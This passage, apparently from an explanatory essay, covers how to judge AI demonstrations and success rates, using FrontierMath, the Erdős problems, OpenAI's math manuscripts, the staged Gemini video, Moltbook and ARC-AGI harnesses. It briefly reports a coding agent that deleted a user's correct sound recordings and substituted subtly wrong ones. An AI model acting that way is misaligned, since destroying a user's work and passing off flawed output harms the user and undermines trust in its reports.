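Even a known success rate applies only to the task measured. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) distinguishes "performance", which is doing a specific task, from "competence", which is the broader ability we would expect of a person who did it. He argues that people see a machine perform a task, assume it has the matching competence, and so grossly overestimate what machines can do.

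Brooks's first example is chess. A computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of programs that ran on laptops had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. A strong human player can teach others by explaining why certain kinds of move are good. The programs searched through possible moves, and the only explanation for a choice was that it left the opponent with worse options. Brooks concludes that improving their play further brought them no closer to competence in chess.

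He also discusses a program that correctly labelled a photograph as showing a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could write that label would also know where the baby was and how its eyes and feet fit together. The program only roughly estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a baby, and a collage of misplaced body parts could have fooled it. It would have been useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick up the baby.

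Inferring competence from performance works fairly well for people, since someone who can do one task in a field can usually do similar ones. *A Bear Case* argues that this inference fails for language models, which can be very good at one task and bad at a very similar one, even when any human who could do the first could do both. If that is right, the tax agent's record on salaried employees may be a poor guide to how it handles someone who also rents out a room. Testing it on such cases would show whether it can handle them.

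Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has limits as an argument against AI. The missing competence doesn't matter to a buyer who wants only a chess opponent and has no use for a program that can teach. The gap can also close. Programs that outline each object in a photograph became routine within a few years of his essay, whereas nearly two decades of better chess programs had not produced one that could explain its moves. The distinction is a reason not to assume the competence, but it can't be used to estimate how soon the competence will arrive.

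### Rare successes as an early sign

The best defence of demonstrations is that rare successes often become common soon afterwards. Someone who waits for reliable performance before taking a capability seriously may have little time to prepare for it.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini offers his own mistake as a warning. He treated early language models as research toys. When one of them could explain jokes, he thought it was cute and wanted to hear when it could do something useful. He now finds such models extremely useful in his own work and says he was very wrong about their potential. *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* similarly points out that many of AI's most impressive abilities are in areas where it was basically useless five years earlier. For example, AI couldn't write working code until 2021, and then only in short snippets.

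The defence can be measured with FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved four problems in both runs and another four in only one. A video of the model solving a problem it solved only once would have shown a real success that it failed to repeat in the other run.

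GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that by 12 September AI had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the benchmark saturated. A sceptic who dismissed the early successes as flukes could have held that view for 14 months before later results contradicted it.

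The scores aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, leaving 43 problems. A correct answer to a flawed problem can be marked wrong, so some of the rise may come from better problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the earlier 48 problems with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what cheating would produce. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

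People who followed the benchmark also underestimated progress on it. In early May 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at about 4%. They thought 60–70% was the most likely range.

#### Testing the defence

FrontierMath Tier 4 is also a selected example. People remember and talk about benchmarks that AI mastered quickly for much the same reasons that companies publish their best videos. The Manifold forecast was selected too, since a forecast that turned out about right would have made a less interesting example. To learn how often rare successes become common, someone would have to list everything that AI could do only occasionally at some date, and then track every item.

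Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case for AI progress. Its answers are easy to check, which helps a company train a model and notice when the model has succeeded. Models could improve more slowly at work without a clear right answer.

People demonstrated early that AI could do legal research, but it remained unreliable. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who has worked with AI in litigation for more than 14 years, uses it to draft briefs. Yet in *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think*, Losey (2026) reports that AI still tended to invent facts and law almost three years after a model passed the American bar exam. He cites a catalogue of nearly a thousand court decisions worldwide that involve such inventions. The count doesn't measure how often AI makes this mistake, because it also rises when more lawyers use AI, and some of them probably used old models. Losey also wrote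 in February 2026, before several generations of newer models. Still, even one invented case in a brief can bring a lawyer sanctions, so the last few per cent of errors matter far more in legal work than on a mathematics benchmark.

Brooks expects this pattern to be common. He later wrote that, unless people carefully restrict how they use an AI system, it will encounter a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. That would explain how a system can do well in a demonstration but remain unreliable for years. FrontierMath suggests that "decades" is too strong for problems with fixed answers, but a benchmark doesn't include special cases such as unexpected users, missing documents and changed rules.

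A newer benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, may provide a fairer test. It tested five AIs on 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with the same budget of $300 per problem for each AI. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the others scored nothing. Bloom picked these problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, so the low score doesn't contradict Astra's other results. Because the list is fixed, anyone can later count how many of the remaining problems AI has solved and how many it hasn't.

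### A worked example: "Something Big Is Happening"

On 9 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, published an essay warning people outside the industry about what was coming. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, put its audience at more than 55 million views in 24 hours. The main claims of Shumer (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, cover the whole scale:

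| Claim in the essay | Level |
|---|---|
| An AI built an app on its own while he was away from his computer for four hours | 1: it happened once |
| The result is "usually perfect" | 2: it happens reliably |
| Law, finance, medicine and other screen work will follow programming | 3: it extends to other tasks |
| The tasks that AI can complete grew from about ten minutes to nearly five hours in a year | 4: it is improving |
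| That length doubles every seven months, and perhaps now every four | 5: it is improving faster |
| AI is helping to build its successors, and an intelligence explosion has begun | 6: the improvement sustains itself |

Few critics dispute that AI can build an app. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that it completes complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed. They mainly object that the essay they criticize spreads fear when it should have encouraged people to use AI. This objection concerns how to respond to AI and doesn't address any of the six claims.

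The evidence is much weaker for "usually perfect", a phrase from *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided* (Shumer, 2026), the shortened version that Fortune published. Shumer gives no count of apps or errors. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, notes that he also doesn't name an app or say what happened when real users tried it, and a column in TribLive calls the essay "more testimony than evidence". Readers who rely on that testimony should also consider that Shumer sells AI tools and that, as Kumar recalls, independent researchers couldn't reproduce the results he had claimed for a model in 2024.

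The critics' evidence on reliability is thin too. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose AI coding agent once deleted correct sound recordings from her app and substituted subtly wrong ones. Her story shows that the AI isn't always perfect, but Shumer didn't claim it was. Marcus also quotes a skilled programmer who agrees that one can now describe a program, leave the AI to write it, and sometimes get the right answer. Shumer's "usually" could mean 90% of the time and the programmer's "sometimes" 30%, but neither man has the numbers to show how often the AI succeeds.

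Shumer's argument that the change will spread to other professions relies mostly on what happened to programmers. He also cites a managing partner at a law firm who finds AI as useful as a team of associates. Losey answers with a study that put GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile on the written parts of the bar exam, among people who had passed. That model was already old, and even an excellent exam performance wouldn't establish the competence a client needs. Losey's other main argument is that drafting a brief differs from signing it, because a lawyer can lose their licence and an AI can't. Shumer's essay partly allows for this, since it lists jobs with licensed accountability among those that AI will displace more slowly.

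The claims about pace have better support, because they rest on METR's measurements of time horizons. Marcus objects that METR requires only a 50% success rate and that its tasks are about coding. Both points limit what we can infer about reliability and other professions, but AI can still improve at coding tasks that it completes half the time. The essay's figures are hard to reconcile. Growth from ten minutes to five hours is thirtyfold, but doubling every seven months gives about 3.3-fold growth in a year, and doubling every four months gives eightfold. Perhaps the ten-minute model was more than a year old.

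It was reasonable to suggest that the doubling time had shortened. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) also reports that it fell from about seven months to three or four, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But the essay's forecast barely depends on this acceleration. Shumer predicts AI that works alone for days within a year, weeks within two and about a month within three. Starting from five hours, a steady seven-month doubling time gives roughly two working days after one year, a little over a week after two and a month after three.

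Shumer goes well beyond this trend when he advises readers that if AI "even kind of works today" on a task, it will almost certainly do that task near perfectly in six months. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, perhaps the best supporting example, took more than a year to rise from 5% to 97.6%, and legal citations had already taken years.

The claim of an intelligence explosion has the least support. Its main evidence is OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Codex was instrumental in creating itself. As Kumar explains, engineers used early versions of the model to debug deployments and diagnose failed tests, much as programmers use a compiler to build a better compiler. OpenAI's statement therefore establishes only that AI helped with its own development. This doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop, which would presumably begin with AI as a useful tool. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause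 a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the loop that some analysts expect once AI can handle the entire process, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. It also says that current systems struggle with longer and less well-defined tasks. Four months after Shumer's essay, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still discussed AI that fully builds its own successors as something that might happen.

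## Finding how many attempts stand behind a success

Announcements of AI successes often leave out the number of attempts. Shumer, for example, called his AI's apps "usually perfect" without saying how many it had built. With enough attempts, even a very unreliable system will probably succeed at least once, and we can work out how many it needs with simple arithmetic.

### The chance of at least one success

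Suppose an AI agent has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. In every other case there is at least one success, so:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

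If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ p attempts.

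The formula can mislead when attempts are not independent. If an agent always solves one problem in every 100 and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is 1%. Someone who picks a problem at random and has the agent try it 300 times still has only a 1% chance of seeing a success. For a given average rate, repeated attempts at one problem help less when the agent's chances vary more between problems. Dependence can also raise the chance of success, as when a user reads each failed attempt and gives the agent better advice for the next one.

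### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

Benchmark reports often give a figure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs the agent n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The tester then works out what share of all the possible groups of k attempts would contain a success. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, then C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures, and:

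pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts, a writer could correctly report its success rate as 2% (pass@1), about 19% (pass@10) or about 94% (pass@100).

The chance that all k attempts succeed is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k). For this agent and k = 10, the estimate is zero because it succeeded fewer than ten times. Even an agent that succeeded in 180 of its 200 attempts would succeed in all ten only about 34% of the time, although its pass@10 is practically 100%.

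Which figure matters depends on whether someone can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run an agent ten times and keep a version that passes. A household that uses an agent for its taxes each year has no such test, so it needs every return to be right.

### Selection beyond repeated attempts

The attempts behind a success can also include other people's. Suppose 20 people each try five open problems on three AI models, once per problem and model, and every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Each person makes 15 attempts and has a 14% chance of at least one success. Together they make 300 attempts and have a 95% chance of at least one. If only those who succeed post about it, then even if they report all their attempts, most posts will show one success in 15, nearly seven times the true rate.

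The choice of problems can matter even more. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a subset of 100, with a budget of $200 per problem. It resolved none of the 68 problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, with a budget of $300 per problem. Both tests accepted only proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the integer-sequence conjectures as having uncertain mathematical significance, whereas Bloom picked the Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. Someone could accurately report that this model solved 44% of open conjectures or that it solved none, depending on which test they cited.

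Reports can also combine the best results of several models. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. The organisers ran four AI systems, so the success rate of any one of them could have been well below 70%.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. They became an informal test of AI in mathematics. Some are famous, while others were so obscure that hardly anyone had tried them.

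#### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

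Knowing the number of attempts wouldn't have supported this claim, because there were no new solutions. A reader has to check what counts as a success before calculating a success rate.

The search was still useful. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more, according to a chapter by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Mathematicians had wasted considerable effort on problems others had already solved.

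#### Successes without failures

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao as saying in his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, "Successes are announced and failures are not". He added that announcements often leave out the cost and don't make clear how much humans helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Tao also created a public wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it as an observational register of very different kinds of activity. A register like this can show that AI is solving more problems, but not whether it is solving a larger share of those it tries. Measuring that share requires choosing a list of problems in advance and reporting what happened to all of them.

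#### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind spent a week running a mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what remained after each stage of checking:

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the agent tried | 700 | 100% |
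| Answers that passed the agent's own checker | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that humans could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 | 0.6% |

The most common reason a technically correct answer didn't count was the wording of the problem. In 50 cases, the agent solved a version that Erdős didn't mean, often a trivial one. A proof checker such as Lean can't catch this mistake if the statement it receives is wrong.

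For five of the 13 meaningful answers, the agent had found that a solution already existed. For another four, it had apparently worked out a solution itself, but humans later found one in the literature. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese contest for school students. The other four answers were new solutions, two to whole problems and two to parts of problems. Feng and colleagues judge that none would merit a research paper by itself.

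The number of new solutions was once nine. It fell because the team and outside experts found earlier work, not because of mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* gives an intermediate count of five. When the claim is that AI did something first, the number of successes can keep falling after publication.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Feng and colleagues report a rate of 6.5% for meaningfully correct answers, dividing the 13 by the 200 answers that humans graded. Dividing by all 700 problems gives 1.9%, which is closer to the success rate someone would get by giving the agent an open problem from the list. But 1.9% may understate how often the agent was right, since its checker could have rejected some correct answers.

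The team emphasised these counts on Tao's advice. The headline "AI resolves 13 open Erdős problems" would have been defensible, but it would have given a very different impression from four minor new results out of 700 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says mathematicians generally regard the Erdős solutions from around this time as low-hanging fruit.

#### A fixed list and a fixed budget

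FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, avoids several of these difficulties because Bloom fixed the list before the test and a computer checked every proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a 72-hour limit and the $300 budget.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, a score of 3%. The two solutions cost $218 and $247, and it ran out of money on the other 66 problems. With so few successes, its true rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The other four models each scored zero, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. These scores alone are weak evidence that Astra was better than any one of them.

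Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Adamczewski and Bloom also report how often it succeeded on each:

| Problem | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 548 | 1 | 3 |
| 571 | 1 | 3 |
| 56 other problems | 0 | 172 |

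Whether Astra succeeded depended mostly on the problem. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If each attempt had independently had that chance, the successes would probably have fallen on about 13 different problems instead of five. Running Astra many more times on the other problems might therefore have achieved little. One of the successes on problem 1 came during the original benchmark run but didn't count because, at $405, it was over budget.

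Someone who wanted a dramatic headline could have truthfully written that AI had disproved problem 1, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The headline "AI fails on 97% of important open problems" would also have been true of the same model.

By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by AI or by people. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. The 3% was a fair measure of what Astra could do with $300 and one attempt, but a poor guide to how long the problems would stay open.

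### Why a low success rate can still matter

A 3% success rate, which would make a tax agent useless, can be valuable in mathematics because one correct proof settles a problem permanently and Lean can reject the failures without taking up a mathematician's time. At $300 an attempt, two successes in 68 attempts cost about $10,000 each. Counting all the extra attempts, the total was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. Either price may be modest, because Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

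One result can also lead to others. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. The idea behind the disproof is just as valuable however many other problems the model had failed to solve.

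Comparing Astra's 3% with a human success rate of zero on the same 68 problems is unfair to people, because a list of open problems excludes everything that mathematicians have already solved. A fair comparison would require giving people and AI the same problems before either had tried them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes only that AI breakthroughs in mathematics are "real but still fairly uncommon".

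### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times covered the release in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, whose headline continued "It Just Cracked Hundreds More". There are fewer separate results than manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

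This time OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems. That is only a rough guide to the success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved problems that OpenAI left out. But some of the published results solve only part of a problem, and some may be wrong.

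It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific that they suspected the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If a model generates its own problems, they could be skewed towards ones it is likely to solve, and a 9% success rate would then mean much less than the same rate on a list that someone like Bloom chose.

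OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but this figure also leaves out the failures. If they took about as long, the model spent roughly 12,000 hours on the 4,000 problems, or about 32 hours for each published family. The failures may well have taken longer, since failed attempts in Epoch AI's test ran until they used up the budget.

#### How much anyone has checked

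Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalised results at 300. That is about 42% of the 722 papers OpenAI published, so the two reports may be describing the same count. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification. Whichever figure is right, a computer has checked at most about half the results.

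Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day and revised 14 others. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Results that build on one another can fail together, so the 722 results are not all independent pieces of evidence.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that counts only those in which someone found a fatal error in the first day. The true error rate could be much higher, because few people had read the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. His 30 were not a random sample, so they can't show how much of the collection is important.

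Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. With that list, mathematicians could see whether the failures were mainly on famous problems, mainly in particular fields, or spread fairly evenly. They could also give the same problems to other models.

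### When nobody publishes the number of attempts

It is often worth asking how many problems the agent tried, how many times it tried each, whether anyone set the list beforehand, and what the failures cost. When OpenAI announced Astra's results in August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called them "a selection of ten results". eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that the denominator was missing and called for a test on a list of problems set in advance, with every failure counted. Two months later, OpenAI published the approximate number of problems behind its larger release but still didn't list the failures.

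If nobody answers, a reader can sometimes work out an upper limit by dividing the total budget by the lowest plausible cost of an attempt. This limit can be far above the real number. In the extra runs of FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI spent $220,000, and its cheapest success cost $47. Someone who knew only those two figures would conclude that Epoch AI had made at most about 4,700 attempts, when it had made about 200.

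The time available puts a useful limit on how many attempts a hobbyist with one subscription could have made, but rarely on how many a laboratory could have made. If an attempt takes 15 hours, one copy of a model can make 11 attempts in a week, while a laboratory running a thousand copies can make 11,000.

Even a loose upper limit on the number of attempts can rule out very low success rates. If an announcement shows one success and there can't have been more than 300 independent attempts, a success rate below about one in 6,000 is implausible, because 300 attempts at that rate would produce a success less than 5% of the time. The limit doesn't rule out high success rates, since the agent might have succeeded on its first attempt.

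If readers can't find out how many attempts were made or put a sensible limit on the number, they can still treat the success as proof that AI has done the task at least once. In August, someone who had checked one of Astra's ten results could have written "AI has solved a mathematical problem that had been open for decades". To write "AI can now solve open problems in mathematics", which readers could take as a claim of reliability, they would also have needed to know the number of failures.

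## Checking how a demonstration was produced

An accurate success rate can still mislead if it counts tasks where a person helped the system. Suppose an engineer had told the invented repair agent where to look for 50 of the 60 bugs it fixed. Its 30% success rate would then be a poor guide to how well it would do alone.

So readers also need to know how a result was produced. They can ask whether anyone edited or staged the record, what people contributed, what was already known, what harness and budget the system had, who verified the result, and whether anyone has repeated it. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The earlier questions usually take less work to answer, and a bad answer to one can make the rest unnecessary.

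### Edited and staged recordings

In December 2023, Google promoted its new Gemini model with a video that seemed to show someone talking with the model about what it was seeing. The Decoder (2023) reported that the demonstration involved no voice interaction and did not take place in real time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had prompted the model with text and still frames from the footage.

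Google had disclosed in a footnote that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. A viewer who read this could reasonably have assumed that Google had changed nothing else. Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That is fair if she meant that Gemini produced the answers, but viewers were judging a conversation that hadn't taken place.

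A person who picks a still frame has already decided which moment matters, which is a large part of following a live scene. Typing the question also means the model doesn't have to understand speech. The video was still evidence that Gemini could answer typed questions about chosen images, but The Decoder noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already do this. Google had staged the part that looked like a big advance, in which Gemini seemed to follow a live scene and speech.

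Some edits don't affect what a demonstration is meant to show. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes a video of a model playing puzzle games, which OpenAI labels as sped up. The video is meant to show whether the model solves the puzzles, so its speed hardly matters. The same edit would undermine a video meant to show how quickly the model works.

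### What people contributed

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion, invented a secret language and declared humanity obsolete. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen. Fortune (2026) reports that he later called it a "dumpster fire".

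The posts were interesting mainly because agents seemed to have come up with them unprompted, but Moltbook could not ensure this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security flaw let people post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook.

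#### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li tried to measure human involvement across all 226,938 posts from the site's first 14 days. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever they like will make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

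coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ average interval

An agent that posts at intervals of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.09. One that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average interval but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

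These percentages are uncertain because Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and 82% of the agents had posted too rarely to classify. Irregular timing can also occur without human involvement. For example, an agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts on only half of its visits, at random, would have a coefficient of about 0.7, so Li's method would classify it as ambiguous.

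The main check on the method came from a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But Li also finds that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which conflicts with the first conclusion.

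Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral phenomena, such as the religion, started with a clearly autonomous agent, but timing was informative for only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Stewart's tracing of individual screenshots is better evidence that people were behind some of the famous posts.

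#### What other analyses add

Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to post every four hours to promote a new religion, then leave it alone. This may be why *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found posts spread almost evenly over the 24 hours of the day, a sign of automation, on a site where people decided much of what the agents talked about.

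Some agents probably did write their own posts. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) presents three agents and argues that machine signatures in their activity rule out a human puppeteer. Three selected cases can't show how common such agents were. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers about 93% of the posts from the first 61 days, concludes that outsiders can't tell whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

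That uncertainty undermines Moltbook as a sign of takeoff, because the argument depends on the agents having acted on their own. Even if they did, Moltbook would show that existing models behaved unusually, not that new models were improving faster.

### What was already known

Suppose a company announces that its AI helped discover a new enzyme, and a university group then says it had studied the enzyme for four years and shared its findings with the AI.

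Both accounts could be true, since "helped" can mean anything from tidying up an analysis to supplying the central idea. How much the AI contributed depends on what the findings contained. If the group had shared measurements it couldn't explain and the AI explained them, that would be a real scientific contribution, but the AI might only have restated the explanation if it was already in the material.

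This kind of prior knowledge is harder to detect than the published solutions that GPT-5 found to supposedly open Erdős problems. Anyone can search the literature, but only the people involved can share the conversations, drafts and laboratory notes that show who had which idea first. Another good test would be to give the same model the question without the group's findings and see how far it gets.

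Prior knowledge also affects claims about speed. If people work on a project for four years and an AI then completes the last step in a week, a headline could truthfully report a discovery in a week. Readers might compare that week with the four years, even though it covers only the last step.

### The harness and the budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private set of games, and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day.

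The difference came from the harness. A game requires many separate requests to the model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

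| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The better runs were also cheaper, so a larger budget doesn't explain the higher score. The model scored much higher in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first at maximum effort.

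The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because every model is tested with the same minimal harness. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it made this comparison itself. The comparison makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, when the like-for-like figure is about eight times.

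An eightfold improvement is still very large, so the headline that the number came from "a harness, not the model" overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. If these changes also tripled the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%, far below Astra with similar help, and most of the gap would come from the model.

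Other harnesses may help more. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product. If it is accurate, much of what looks like a jump between models could have been available from older models with a better harness. Similarly, two existing models could prove one of Astra's ten mathematical results once people asked them to.

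### Who verified the result

The best-documented demonstration of 2026 may be the port of Bun, a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He discloses both facts, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

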